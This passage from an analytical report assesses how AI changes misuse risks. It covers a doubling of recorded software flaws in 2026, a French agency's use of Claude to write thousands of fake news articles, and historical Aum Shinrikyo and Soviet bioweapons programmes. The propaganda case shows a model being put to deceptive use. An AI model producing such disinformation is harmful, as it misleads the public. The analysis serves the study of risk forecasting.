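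By mid-November 2026, people and AI systems had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. This change does not appear in the incident figures. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

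Attackers used 1.4 per cent of flaws in both years, but the total rose from at most 50,000 in 2025 to 100,000 in 2026. At that rate, they would have used no more than 700 flaws in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026, so a security team had at least twice as many urgent fixes to consider.

The share of flaws exploited held steady, so attackers seem to have exploited the extra flaws about as often as the old ones. If AI had only helped defenders find obscure flaws that attackers never touched, attackers would still have exploited about 700, and the share would have dropped to 0.7 per cent. The final share for 2026 may be higher, because attackers have had less time to exploit the most recently recorded flaws.

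These figures count exploited flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that criminals used against one company counts the same as one they used against 10,000. That may be why officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation even as the number of exploited flaws grew. The figures also don't show who the attackers were, since a state and a teenager can exploit the same flaw.

### Nearly 9,000 articles and few readers

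Propaganda is a clearer case of output without much effect. A French digital advertising agency, which Anthropic calls GTG-54002, used Claude to write or rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news websites. It published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. The agency also ran a matching account on X for each site and more than 250 other fake accounts that commented on the stories. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

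Hardly anyone seems to have responded to the articles. Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far propaganda spreads beyond the accounts that post it. The articles appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no sign that they reached people outside the network.

An estimate based on the number of articles would have greatly exaggerated the operation's influence. There are still reasons not to dismiss the operation. Anthropic shut the account down before the sites had much time to attract readers, and it cannot fully see what happens to content after it leaves Claude. The agency also designed its articles to raise the sites' positions in search results, which might have brought an audience later.

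Most of the operations that reached people already had an audience. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic broadcast material every day on an FM radio station, and Anthropic rated that operation two categories higher. AI can write equally well for a radio station and an unknown website, but the station already has listeners. As in the weapons cases, the organisation that already had the means of delivery gained more from the same model.

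### Two weapons programmes before AI

Two older weapons programmes show that analysts can misjudge both what a group is doing and how well its efforts will work. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had plenty of money, university-trained scientists and several years to work. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) studied its programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly through interviews with imprisoned members. The cult repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in the early 1990s and apparently harmed nobody. Its chemical weapons killed about 20 people in two attacks, but it produced far less than the roughly 70 tonnes of nerve agent it had planned to make.

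Anyone judging the cult by its scientists and money would have expected far worse attacks than it carried out. Danzig and colleagues attributed much of the gap to a lack of practical knowledge. Some of the cult's other failures were mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, so its record may understate what a similar group could do with AI.

The Japanese police made the opposite error. They knew the Aum cult well, and many people suspected it in the disappearance of a lawyer and his family in 1989. After its first deadly nerve gas attack, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, investigators focused on a local man who was himself one of the victims. They raided the cult's main sites only after the subway attack. A list of dangerous groups would have been of little use without a way to discover Aum's weapons programme.

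Outsiders also underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian drug research. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and continued long after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. Western governments suspected a violation, especially after an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not grasp Biopreparat's scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

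Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that the Soviet programme achieved less than its resources suggested, partly because secrecy kept scientists from sharing what they had learned. Western analysts could therefore underestimate the programme's size while overestimating what each of its laboratories could produce.

### Whether the errors run one way

Forecasts seem to run too high when hands-on work is the obstacle, as with the laboratory trial and Aum's failures. They seem to run too low when the whole task is digital, as with the written virology test and the NCSC's predictions about moving through networks and about automated attacks.

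Although phishing and propaganda are entirely digital, AI seems to have achieved less in both than the volume of messages and articles would suggest. Their success depends on whether people believe an email or choose to read a website, which an AI agent cannot ensure by doing more work. An agent attacking a server, by contrast, can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again.

How quickly the AI can check its own progress may therefore be a better dividing line than whether the work is digital or physical. The AI gets fast feedback when it answers test questions with known answers during training or looks for a way into a computer, and much slower feedback from cells in a dish or from voters. This distinction would explain more of the cases, but it was proposed after the results were known, and a few forecasts cannot confirm it.

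The direction of the error also depends on what someone is forecasting. The NCSC underestimated what AI would be able to do in computer attacks, but the increase in attacks it predicted had not shown up in its own counts by August 2026. A forecaster who corrected for the first error by raising every estimate of cyber risk would probably overestimate the damage so far.

Timing may also explain some of the pattern. AI improved quickly throughout this period, so forecasts with distant deadlines were likely to be too low, while AI had no time to improve much before a trial only weeks away. The experts who expected AI to match virologists after 2030 were predicting progress, whereas those who predicted the Active Site results were judging models that already existed. If laboratory robots take over more of the work that the novices failed at, predictions about biology could become too low for the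 same reason that predictions about hacking did.
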